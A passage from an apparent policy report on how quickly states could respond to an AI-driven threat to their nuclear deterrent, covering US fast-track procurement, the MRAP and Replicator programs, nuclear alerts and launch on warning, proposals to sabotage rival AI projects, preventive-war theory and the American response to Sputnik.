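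Writing new doctrine can also take much less time than building the weapons it calls for. The 2018 posture review called for two additions to the Navy's arsenal. The Navy deployed the first, a less powerful version of an existing submarine warhead, within about two years. The Biden administration tried to cancel the second, a new nuclear cruise missile, but Congress kept the program going. The Navy plans to field the missile by 2032, 14 years after the review.

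### Peacetime averages and a crisis

Ministers could postpone Dreadnought and the Air Force could stretch out production of its cruise missile to save money, because neither expected an attack in the meantime. A frightened government could move faster by waiving reviews, outbidding other employers for welders and accepting a less capable weapon. The United States did so after Sputnik, and Polaris and Minuteman, its first submarine-launched and solid-fuel land-based missiles, both entered service within about five years.

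The averages are therefore a poor forecast of a country's fastest possible pace, but they show how much it would have to speed up. In the earlier illustration, the defender has three years of warning, from year 1 to year 4. A twelve-year program that began at the first sign would finish in year 13, leaving a nine-year window of vulnerability. Halving the program to six years would still leave a three-year window, and closing it entirely would require finishing the program in three years.

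The Columbia yard more than doubled its output within months, so a twofold improvement in construction is believable. Nothing in the recent American record suggests a fourfold improvement across a whole program, from requirement to trained crews. The most likely limit is skilled labor. A country trying to speed up submarines, silos and missiles at the same time would hire from the same small pool of workers, and new welders and nuclear engineers take years to train. A defender would do better to choose something simple that it already knows how to make.

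Peacetime habits would also last until leaders believed they were in a crisis. Suppose the defender starts its twelve-year program at the first sign, in year 1, but works at the normal pace for two years while officials argue about the evidence. It then speeds up fourfold and finishes the remaining ten years of work in two and a half. The response is ready in year 5.5, a year and a half after the attacker's capability. If the defender had worked at the faster pace from the start, its response would have been ready in year 4, at the same time as the attacker's capability.

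## Fast-track procurement and emergency powers

The Navy decoy in the earlier example would wait at least 21 months for its first funding under the normal budget calendar. American law offers several ways around that calendar and the contracting and testing rules that follow it. These shortcuts have worked well for equipment that companies already knew how to make, and much less well for new technology.

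### The main American routes

| Route | What officials can skip | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent capability acquisition | Most rules on requirements, testing, production and choosing a contractor | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Yearly spending caps |
| Middle tier of acquisition | The standard process for approving requirements | The acquisition chiefs of the military services | Programs should finish within five years |
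| Other transaction agreements | Most federal contracting rules | Authorized contracting officials | Mainly for research and prototypes |
| Defense Production Act | The usual order in which companies fill their contracts | The president, who delegates much of the power | Congress has to keep renewing it |
| Public Law 85-804 | Many limits on changing contracts, paying in advance and covering contractors' losses | The president and departments the president authorizes | Requires a declared national emergency |

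Urgent capability acquisition is the fastest route. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, as of the end of 2024, mainly covers proven equipment that troops can have within two to 24 months. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense must state in writing that a gap in equipment is likely to cause combat casualties, endangers a current or expected operation, or leaves the country open to serious harm from a cyberattack. An official they appoint then tries to award a contract within 15 days. Testers report any defects, but these do not automatically stop deployment. If the full solution will take too long, the official must field a stopgap.

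The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million a year on each of those three kinds of need. A submarine decoy might qualify as preparation for an expected operation, but it better fits a 2023 law that lets the Navy secretary, with the defense secretary's approval, start countering an emerging threat using money the Navy already has. All such projects across the Pentagon may cost no more than $100 million a year, a tenth of the development cost that normally makes a program major. The Navy would have a year to move the decoy into a regular program, and could extend that once. If it started in March 2027, the extension would last until March 2029, by which time Congress would probably have passed the fiscal 2029 budget. The Navy would gain 19 months if the early work was cheap enough to fit under the cap.

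Other transaction agreements are contracts exempt from most procurement rules. They appeal to technology companies that avoid defense work because of its paperwork, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition. They shorten negotiations but do not provide funding.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industrial production. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III allows loans, subsidies and purchase commitments that encourage companies to expand. President Trump used the act in June 2026 because of limits on munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

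The Defense Production Act could be unavailable when the country needs it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in October and November 2025. The first covered the entire Gulf War, and officials had to rely on other laws to put military orders first. Most of the act's powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A bill that the Congressional Research Service (2026) summarized in August would extend them by five years but set conditions on the power to put government orders first.

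Public Law 85-804, from 1958, lets the government raise the price of an existing contract to rescue a struggling contractor. It also lets the government promise to cover losses from unusually dangerous work, including nuclear work that no insurer would accept. The law requires a national emergency, but this is a weak limit because the United States has had at least one in force for decades.

### How the middle tier has performed

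Congress created the middle tier in 2015 for programs that should take two to five years. Under the U.S. Code, officials have six months to approve a requirement. A "rapid prototyping" program should then field a prototype with some military use within five years, while a "rapid fielding" program should start production within six months and finish within five years. In the earlier illustration, a middle-tier response that began in year 1 and used all the time allowed would finish in year 6.5, leaving a two-and-a-half-year window of vulnerability.

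Many programs have not kept to the timetable. GAO found in its July 2026 assessment that 18 of 40 programs had entered the middle tier with immature technology between 2018 and 2025. GAO rates maturity on a nine-point scale and looks for at least a seven for most weapons, meaning a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programs started at three or four, with technology that had worked only in a laboratory. Another 11 programs began without identifying which technologies they depended on.

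The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an aircraft from the 1970s, entered the middle tier with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber is now expected to take 14 years from its middle-tier start to an initial capability. A Navy hypersonic anti-ship missile program left the middle tier early with nothing to field. The Army has tried three times in eight years to develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. GAO reported in June 2026 that nearly 10,000 of the headsets are going into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs.

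Meeting the deadline can also mean testing less. The Air Force cut the planned flight tests of its hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and officials still had almost no time to spare, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines*. One serious failure would probably prevent them from finishing the tests within five years.

GAO sees growing evidence that middle-tier programs do not deliver usable weapons faster. But it mainly reviews the most expensive programs, which might have been late under any procurement process, and it did not compare them with similar weapons bought in the normal way. The figures show that the five-year limit is often unrealistic, but they are not enough to determine whether the middle tier saved any time.

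The Pentagon has agreed to require that programs either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. This should make the middle tier more dependable, but it would exclude the newest ideas. A country facing an unfamiliar AI-designed sensor might need a countermeasure that exists only in the laboratory, and its response time would still include the years needed to develop it.

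### The mine-resistant vehicles of 2007

By 2008, homemade bombs had caused about three-quarters of American combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls, which deflect blasts from below, protected their crews far better than the standard Humvee. The Pentagon bought more than 16,000 of these mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. Sullivan (2009) described the program to Congress for GAO in *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*.

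| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders make an urgent request for 1,169 armored vehicles |
| November 2006 | The Marine Corps orders the first 144 MRAPs |
| Early 2007 | Nine companies receive contracts, and testing begins in March |
| May 2007 | The defense secretary makes MRAP the Pentagon's top acquisition priority |
| October 2007 | The program reaches initial operational capability |
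| May 2008 | Companies have delivered 9,121 vehicles |
| July 2009 | Companies have built 16,204 vehicles, of which 13,848 are in the field |

The MRAP program took about 33 months from the first request to initial capability, and 21 of those months passed before the first order. The Marine Corps first answered the request with extra armor for Humvees, but commanders kept asking for something stronger. Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in December 2006, later wrote that bureaucracy had stopped several earlier attempts to buy MRAPs, according to Defense News' *30 Years*.

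Once the Pentagon committed itself, MRAP production rose quickly. Young, Greenwalt and Hoover (2007), three of the officials involved, told Congress that companies could build fewer than ten MRAPs a month in December 2006. They built 161 in July 2007 and delivered more than 500 in the five weeks before November 4. Gates had given the program a DX rating, the highest priority for scarce materials, but the officials noted that the rating could not create capacity. Suppliers could make fewer than 1,000 suitable tires a month in July, and needed new molds and a second manufacturer to reach a planned 17,000 in January. The Pentagon committed nearly $200 million to expand the supply of specialty steel, relaxed some specifications and waived restrictions on foreign steel. The monthly steel supply rose from about 8,400 tons to 20,900, though the demand caused shortages in other defense programs.

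The program also had far more money than the urgent-acquisition law now allows. Congress provided $5.4 billion in fiscal 2007, 27 times the current annual cap for any one kind of urgent need. It then added $5.2 billion in a temporary funding bill, and the Pentagon ordered 2,400 more vehicles within days. Total procurement funding reached about $22.7 billion, or $1.4 million per vehicle. Some companies bought steel and built factories at their own risk because they expected more orders.

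The Pentagon completed MRAP in under three years, more than four times as fast as the average major program. That comparison overstates how much the Pentagon sped up procurement, because the companies were mostly adapting trucks they already knew how to build and so avoided most of the development work that makes other weapons slow. Sullivan thought other programs could copy MRAP's use of proven technology, simple requirements and competition. But they could not all be given top priority or emergency funding, as MRAP was.

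In the earlier illustration, a 33-month response to a sign in year 1 would be ready late in year 3, about three months before the attacker's capability. But the MRAP timeline is counted from when commanders asked for the vehicles, after bombs had been killing American troops for well over a year. Daily casualties also kept Congress and the Pentagon aware of why the program mattered, whereas a rival's improving ability to find submarines would cause no casualties until a war began.

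Fast procurement had drawbacks that may be harder to accept in a nuclear force. The Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began, and later tests and experience showed that the vehicles performed poorly off-road and were complicated to maintain. Troops could discover these problems by using the vehicles, but a navy might not learn that its decoys failed to fool an enemy's sensors until the enemy attacked the real submarines.

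### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. A former defense official said the program had fielded only hundreds by the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). T.S. Allen, who ran the program until the summer of 2025, also put the number in the hundreds, with "thousands more on contract", DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The Pentagon kept most details secret, so there is no official public count by type or date.

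Replicator had some of the same advantages as MRAP. The deputy secretary of defense promoted it publicly, and the first purchases included existing products such as the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles before diving onto its target. But even if Congress approved every funding request, Replicator would receive about $1 billion, less than a twentieth of MRAP's funding. That total consists of $300 million the Pentagon asked to move from other purposes in the fiscal 2023 budget, $200 million it received for 2024 and $500 million it requested for 2025.

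The drones also had to meet harder requirements. They needed long range and tolerance of bad weather to fight in the Pacific, and the Pentagon wanted software that would let different drones work together. No American unit was losing people each week for lack of these drones. Bill Greenwalt, one of the three officials who testified about MRAP in 2007, told Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system could meet Replicator's schedule only in rare cases that avoided the normal budget rules.

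The count of hundreds of drones delivered may understate Replicator's results if most of the contracted drones arrived soon afterward. An army that receives 3,000 drones a few months late has still bought them much faster than it normally would. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new group under Special Operations Command in late 2025, and there are no later public figures on deliveries. Replicator suggests that for a defender with three years of warning, buying existing equipment and having a senior sponsor may not be enough without emergency funding.

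### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 aims to manage related weapons as a group so that officials can move effort between them. It notes that the Pentagon has no fully funded route for combining commercial sensors, communications and weapons into a working system within 24 months of a military request, and proposes looking into one. Such a route would be as useful to a government building the capability to disarm a rival as to a defender.

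Congress followed in December with an acquisition title in the fiscal 2026 defense act. The title requires the secretary of defense to make sure the acquisition system delivers what the forces need "expeditiously". It also encourages competition and the use of commercial products. Much of its effect will depend on the guidance the Pentagon writes.

The most direct change for nuclear weapons is the appointment of General Dale White as the single manager for critical weapon systems, including Sentinel, the Minuteman III and the B-21 bomber. He reports to the deputy secretary of defense and can personally approve a program's move from one stage to the next. An expert quoted in Defense One's *Most of the Air Force's biggest programs will now be overseen by* (2025) thought this centralization conflicted with the Pentagon's stated approach to acquisition. White's programs were worth nearly $250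 billion by July 2026, according to Air University, the Air Force's education center. He could become a bottleneck if several run into trouble at once.

White (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in April that a new agreement would raise annual B-21 production capacity by 25 percent. If the factory uses all the extra capacity, it will build a given number of bombers in 20 percent less time. Congress had provided $4.5 billion for the expansion, so the improvement cannot be credited to the new management structure alone. The increase is also still planned, and deliveries do not yet reflect it.

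No published figures show that the reforms have shortened a program. The average time to initial capability rose in GAO's 2026 assessment, but most of the data came from 2025, before the changes could have had much effect. GAO found that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with similar aims. Most of the 48 programs it surveyed also reported problems with their acquisition workforce and were not replacing staff who left. Without enough staff, programs may not be able to use new rules that allow faster contract approvals.

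### What the powers could do for a nuclear program

The urgent-acquisition law covers the Pentagon but not the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that makes American warheads. A new warhead usually needs a pit, the plutonium core that starts the explosion. The United States stopped making pits in large numbers in 1989, and Congress has told the NNSA to make at least 80 a year by 2030, a target the agency has said it will miss. Priority contracts could bring the agency equipment sooner, and Public Law 85-804 could reassure contractors about liability for accidents, but neither would provide trained plutonium workers.

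Skipping safety reviews could even cause delays. In 2013, Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped most work in its plutonium building because of safety lapses, and took years to resume all of it. Reusing old plutonium pits would be quicker than making new ones, since the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) stores thousands from dismantled warheads.

The weapons laboratories also have to certify that a warhead will work. Since 1992 they have done this without nuclear tests, using computer models, experiments and older test data. Procurement powers can't give the laboratories that confidence, although a president could accept more doubt or order a nuclear test. It helps more to change an existing warhead as little as possible, which is how the Navy got its low-yield submarine warhead so soon after the 2018 posture review.

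Submarine yards would benefit from priority access to steel and parts, and from subsidies that help suppliers expand. But if missile submarines got a higher priority rating, some of the added workers and materials would come from attack submarines, much as the MRAP program took steel from other programs. The Defense Production Act is also weaker than it was in 1950. Congress let its powers to requisition property and settle labor disputes expire in 1953, so a president could not use it to take over a shipyard or end a strike.

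Funding, as well as construction, is an obstacle to adding missile silos quickly. During a national emergency, a separate law lets the secretary of defense fund new military construction with money Congress approved for other construction projects. The first Trump administration used it in 2019 to redirect $3.6 billion to a border wall. The same amount would cover less than 3 percent of the estimated cost of the Sentinel missile program, so Congress would still have to pay for almost all of a new missile force.

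No public study shows what share of a nuclear program's schedule these powers could cut. Suppose paperwork, approvals and waiting for money take up three years of a twelve-year program. Eliminating all of that time would still leave nine years. To finish within three, the government would also have to cut most of the time spent on design, testing and construction.

Road netting and decoy missile trucks are much better suited to these powers, because manufacturers already make most of the parts. Even if urgent acquisition took its full 24 months, a defender with three years of warning would have a year to spare. It could still lose more than that year to delay, as the Marines did when they waited 21 months for their first MRAP order while their troops were dying.

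## Responses that need only an order

A government that already owns submarines, missile trucks and bombers can respond to a threat by using them differently. It can raise their alert level, move more of them out of port or garrison, prepare to fire before an attack lands, or let officers launch if the country's leaders are dead. In the earlier illustration, such a response took about seven months and left no window of vulnerability. But the illustration assumed the force could stay on alert for as long as the danger lasted.

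### How quickly an alert takes effect

The United States grades military readiness on a scale called DEFCON, which runs from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 for imminent nuclear war. Smithsonian Magazine counts only four worldwide increases in readiness: in May 1960, in October 1962, in October 1973 and on September 11, 2001.

The 1973 alert came near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. At about 10 p.m. on October 24, a letter reached Washington in which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the Soviet Union might intervene alone. The letter prompted the alert, according to the National Security Archive. Around midnight, while Nixon slept, a handful of senior officials ordered American forces to DEFCON 3. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, the Soviet leadership decided not to respond with an alert of its own,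 and its meeting ended at about 8 a.m. Washington time. Both superpowers had made decisions about nuclear readiness within about ten hours of the letter's arrival.

Forces can carry out such orders within hours or days.

| Step | Order | In effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber units stop training flights to put more aircraft on alert, 1969 | By noon, October 11 | 8 a.m., October 13 (planned) | About two days |
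| US forces go to DEFCON 3, 1973 | Around midnight, October 24 | Early hours of October 25 | Hours |
| US bombers leave alert, 1991 | Evening of September 27 | September 28 | About a day |

The 1969 order was part of a secret test that Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice. In the Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), the defense secretary told Nixon that the first steps required no extra money and no consultation with allies. The 1991 order, from President George H. W. Bush, ended an alert that bombers had kept since the late 1950s. It is weaker evidence of how quickly forces could respond in an emergency, because crews can leave loaded aircraft much faster than they can load them.

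Leaders may take longer to decide on an order than their forces take to carry it out. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962. *Gambling with armageddon* (Sherwin, 2020) recounts that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 eight days later, the only time any American force has done so. A gradual buildup would give leaders less reason to hurry than Kennedy had.

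A quick order may also be a poor match for the threat. In 2001, officials chose DEFCON 3 because it was the fastest way to secure military bases, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, although it was poorly suited to responding to terrorists in hijacked airliners.

### Moving, firing early and delegating

Missile trucks can leave their garrisons within hours if their crews and warheads are ready. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, so its crews might have to fit the warheads first. Submarines between patrols may need days or weeks to prepare to sail, and those in overhaul can't sail.

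Moving forces at random makes them harder to find. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a very advanced AI cannot predict a general's choice if the general makes it by tossing a coin in private. A commander could choose hiding places for missile trucks in the same way. But this would not help against satellites that followed the trucks continuously, since the attacker would not need to predict anything.

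Sending more submarines to sea has a similar limit. Suppose a navy has four missile submarines at sea and three in port that could sail, and an attacker can easily destroy any in port. If the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine at sea, it will sink all four about 81 percent of the time. With seven at sea, its chance of sinking them all falls to about 70 percent. If its chance against each is only 80 percent, the three extra submarines cut its chance of sinking them all from about 41 percent to 21 percent. The real gain could be smaller, because a sensor that finds one submarine will probably find others of the same design.

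Launch on warning can do more for missiles in silos. In the earlier example, only four of a defender's 400 warheads survived the first strike and got past the attacker's missile defenses. If the defender had launched half of its warheads on warning, the same defenses would have let 40 of them through. But the defender must already have satellites and radars that can detect an attack, and the attacker might disable them or kill the defender's leaders first.

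Letting officers launch nuclear weapons without a new order would make killing a country's leaders less useful to an attacker. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that the United States might do this if AI-guided drones threatened to assassinate the president. In May 1957, President Eisenhower approved the basic policy authorizing some commanders to use nuclear weapons in emergencies, but officials did not finish the instructions to commanders until December 1959.

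Goldstein and Salib also describe "dead hand" systems that would launch automatically unless someone canceled the launch at regular intervals. A government would have to build and test such a system, so adopting one would take more than a change of orders. By most accounts, Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, kept some human involvement. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that if Perimeter detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

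### The cost of staying on alert

High alert makes small mistakes more dangerous. On October 25, 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, where pilots started to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

Launch on warning leaves even less time to find such errors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to establish, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do. AI might detect launches faster, but developers would have to train it mainly on simulated attacks. Horowitz expects governments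 to take more of these risks when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. An AI-driven buildup could therefore push a rival to adopt automated warning before the technology was reliable.

Keeping weapons in motion also causes accidents. During the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs detonated, scattering plutonium. Another bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968, and the flights ended soon afterward.

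How long a force can stay on alert depends on how many crews and spare parts it has. The Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 for roughly three to four weeks in 1962. Bomber units also lose practice when they stop training flights, as they did in 1969. An American missile submarine usually patrols for two to three months. If every available submarine sails at once, they will all need supplies and repairs at about the same time, unless some come home early. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969. Because few submarines are available, some recent patrols have lasted more than six months, which is hard on crews and equipment.

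An order can start a less intense alert, which can then last for decades if the government keeps funding it. American bombers stood ready beside their runways from 1957 to 1991, which required extra crews, guards and maintenance.

A rival may also mistake a defensive alert for preparation to attack. Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Sending missile trucks into the countryside would protect them but could also increase that fear.

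### Stopping the rival's AI

A threatened state could instead sabotage the AI project behind the buildup, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict great powers will do. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage attempts to dominate AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, although the name echoes mutual assured destruction. The saboteur acts before it is attacked, so it does not need forces that could survive an attack.

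Large AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the biggest data centers give off too much heat to bury easily, laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come from fragile supply chains. Delaney lists possible actions ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes and a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would destroy electronics across much of the United States. China could also plant malicious code in American models, or merely say it had, which might make the US military afraid to use them. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so conventional weapons can reach such buildings. China would run a much greater risk by bombing American soil, however, because the United States has nuclear weapons and those two countries do not.

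Hendrycks and his coauthors want to make the threat of sabotage more predictable. They propose that governments discuss what would provoke it, start with mild measures, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying data centers in ways that would alarm rivals. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI without human researchers.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this gives rivals a clear line to defend, because a laboratory can automate its research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks might lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has shut down its power grid. That is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try.

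Rivals may also struggle to see how far a project has advanced, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, and that inspections would help. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put it at months to years. Even a few months would be tight for a government that had to detect the recursion, agree that it was dangerous and prepare an attack.

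Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic objection. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage stops its AI program, and a state that defies it may lose the program anyway, so defiance may look like the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This seems right, but it is a much stronger argument that threats would delay the project than that they would stop it.

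The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to risk American domination than nuclear war. Delaney estimates that if China feared American superintelligence and took serious action, there would be about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together with Delaney's estimates for those two steps, this implies about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would delay American AI by at least six months.

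*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than threatening rivals' AI projects. This would be less provocative than sabotage, but it would again depend on how fast the government could build things.

### The temptation to act early

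The theory of preventive war explains why a state that expects to respond too slowly might attack first. Fearon argued in 1995 that rivals should usually be able to find a bargain they both prefer to a costly war. But a state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that this can lead to war when power shifts quickly enough. If the shift comes too fast for earlier concessions to matter, a simplified version of the condition for war is:

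**(p₁ − p₂) × V > total cost of war to both sides**

Here p₁ is the weakening state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance after the shift, and V is the value of what is at stake. If V is 100 and the chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, the weakening state loses 40 by waiting. If the two sides' combined losses from a war would be 30, no credible promise from the rising state will make waiting worthwhile. If the shift took decades, the rising state could make enough concessions along the way to keep the peace.

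A slow reaction cycle makes a weakening state more tempted to attack, because it can't expect its own response to restore the balance in time. A war between nuclear powers could do more harm than anything either side hoped to gain was worth, which is a strong reason not to start one. A cyberattack would do far less harm, so a state has more reason to choose sabotage than war, as long as the sabotage does not escalate.

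Fearon doubts that AI will shift power between nuclear states this much, because he expects threatened states to find ways to keep their second-strike capability. He adds that how quickly and effectively they respond would depend on politics and organization. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that the actual pace of AI matters less to stability than what leaders believe about it. A government could therefore attack to prevent a shift that was never going to happen. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely overall. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match or exceed humans across most tasks) than to stop a rival from getting it first.

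Leaders who feel short of time may also bypass the people who would normally question an attack. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a major advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have required skipping the US government's usual procedures. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends rehearsing when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. Rehearsing could expose bad plans before a crisis, but it would also make an attack quicker to order.

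### How much time these measures buy

Sabotage shortens the window of vulnerability by delaying the attacker's capability. In the earlier illustration, a six-month delay would halve the one-year window left by a crash program but cut the twelve-year window left by ordinary procurement only to eleven and a half. Sabotage would also have to delay the weapons themselves. If AI had already finished designing the interceptors, destroying data centers might do little to slow the factories making them.

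Alerts and dispersal could plausibly protect a force through a one-year window if crews took turns and the attacker could not track missile trucks or submarines once they had moved. They would work poorly over a twelve-year window, because the force would need more crews and equipment long before the end. If the attacker can find weapons on the move, dispersal may fail even in the first week.

Launch on warning can last much longer, but its risk accumulates. If, purely for illustration, it carried a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance over twelve years would be about 11 percent. A government might accept that risk for one year while it built decoys and new launchers, and still have good reason to end the policy once they worked.

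Short alerts also require unusually good intelligence. A government can start building decoys after a vague warning that its missiles will become vulnerable within a few years. But if its forces can stay at high alert for only a month, its leaders have to know in which month to raise the alert.

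## How the United States responded to Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 184 pounds and carried no weapon, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American deterrence depended on bombers at known air bases, and a missile attack might destroy them before they could take off. The United States sent its first missile submarine on patrol 37 months after Sputnik and put its first solid-fuel land-based missiles on alert after five years.

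Much of the work behind the American response to Sputnik had started before the launch, and the Soviet missile force that the United States was racing to counter barely existed. The response is therefore weaker evidence of what a frightened government can do than it appears when compared with today's major American weapon programs, which take about twelve years on average.

### From the launch to the first Minuteman

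| Date | Event | Months after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 1957 | The National Security Council hears the Gaither report on surviving a nuclear attack | 1 |
| December 1957 | The Pentagon accelerates the Polaris submarine missile | 2 to 3 |
| February 7, 1958 | The Pentagon sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 4 |
| February 12, 1958 | President Eisenhower signs the first supplemental defense money | 4 |
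| July 29, 1958 | The space act creates NASA | 10 |
| September 2, 1958 | The National Defense Education Act becomes law | 11 |
| June 1959 | The first Thor missiles become operational in Britain | 20 |
| October 1959 | The first Atlas missile is ready | 24 |
| November 15, 1960 | The first Polaris submarine goes on patrol | 37 |
| October 1962 | The first Minuteman missiles go on alert | 60 |

The new institutions and the first new money came within a year of Sputnik. An official U.S. Air Force history traces both ARPA and NASA to the shock of the launch. The education act paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. These measures could do little to protect American bombers by 1960. A student who started a four-year degree when the education act passed would have graduated in 1962, a few months before the first Minuteman went on alert.

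Missiles took between 20 months and five years. Atlas could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, while Thor and Jupiter had a range of about 1,500 miles and needed bases in Europe. All three burned liquid fuel, which made them awkward to keep ready. Polaris and Minuteman used solid fuel, so crews could keep them ready to fire for long periods.

Within six weeks of Sputnik, the armed services proposed $4 billion to $5 billion of extra spending, according to Fairchild and Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*. Congress eventually voted $1.26 billion for the fiscal year already under way. Without waiting for those funds, the Navy ordered its first two missile submarines on December 31 and began work in January with money borrowed from its other programs, according to *SSBN-598 George Washington-Class FBM Submarines*, from the Federation of American Scientists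 (FAS).

### Programs that predated Sputnik

The Air Force made the Atlas missile its top development priority in May 1954. In September 1955, Eisenhower gave research on intercontinental missiles "the highest priority above all others". Two months later, the Pentagon cut the number of offices and committees that reviewed the program from 42 to 10, according to Neufeld (1990), an Air Force historian. Two years before Sputnik, then, Atlas already had the political backing and short chain of approval that a crisis might produce.

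Work leading to Polaris had also begun before Sputnik. In 1955 a committee led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles that could be based on land or at sea. That November the Navy set up a Special Projects Office to adapt the Army's Jupiter for ships, according to FAS's *SLBM*. Engineers then designed a solid-fuel version, but it weighed about 160,000 pounds and a submarine could carry only four.

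In the summer of 1956, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that scientists could build a much lighter warhead within five years, and asked why the Navy was planning to put a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon. With a lighter warhead and better fuel, designers could shrink the Navy's missile to about 30,000 pounds, and the first submarines carried 16 each. The Pentagon authorized the missile, called Polaris, in December 1956, ten months before Sputnik.

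The Gaither report was also planned before Sputnik. The National Security Council authorized the study on April 4, 1957, exactly six months before the launch, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. More than ninety people worked on it under Rowan Gaither. An equally long study ordered after Sputnik would have reached Eisenhower in May 1958.

On October 1, three days before Sputnik, the Strategic Air Command began keeping some bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. It had been working on the idea since the mid-1950s and wanted a third of its bombers on alert, a goal it reached in May 1960. In December 1957 Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, estimated how many bombers could take off with between half an hour and two hours of warning. He expected the number to rise from 157 at the start of 1958 to 517 a year later, an increase that would require no new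 type of weapon.

Other parts of the response reversed recent cuts. To save money on missiles in the summer of 1957, the Pentagon approved cutting overtime from 13.8 to 8 percent of hours worked, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson proposed suspending production plans for the Thor and Jupiter missiles. Neufeld dates the first reversal to October 5, the day after Sputnik, when Wilson approved a plan for four squadrons each of Atlas and a second intercontinental missile, Titan. Wilson could approve the plan that quickly because the Air Force had already written it.

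### How much time Sputnik saved

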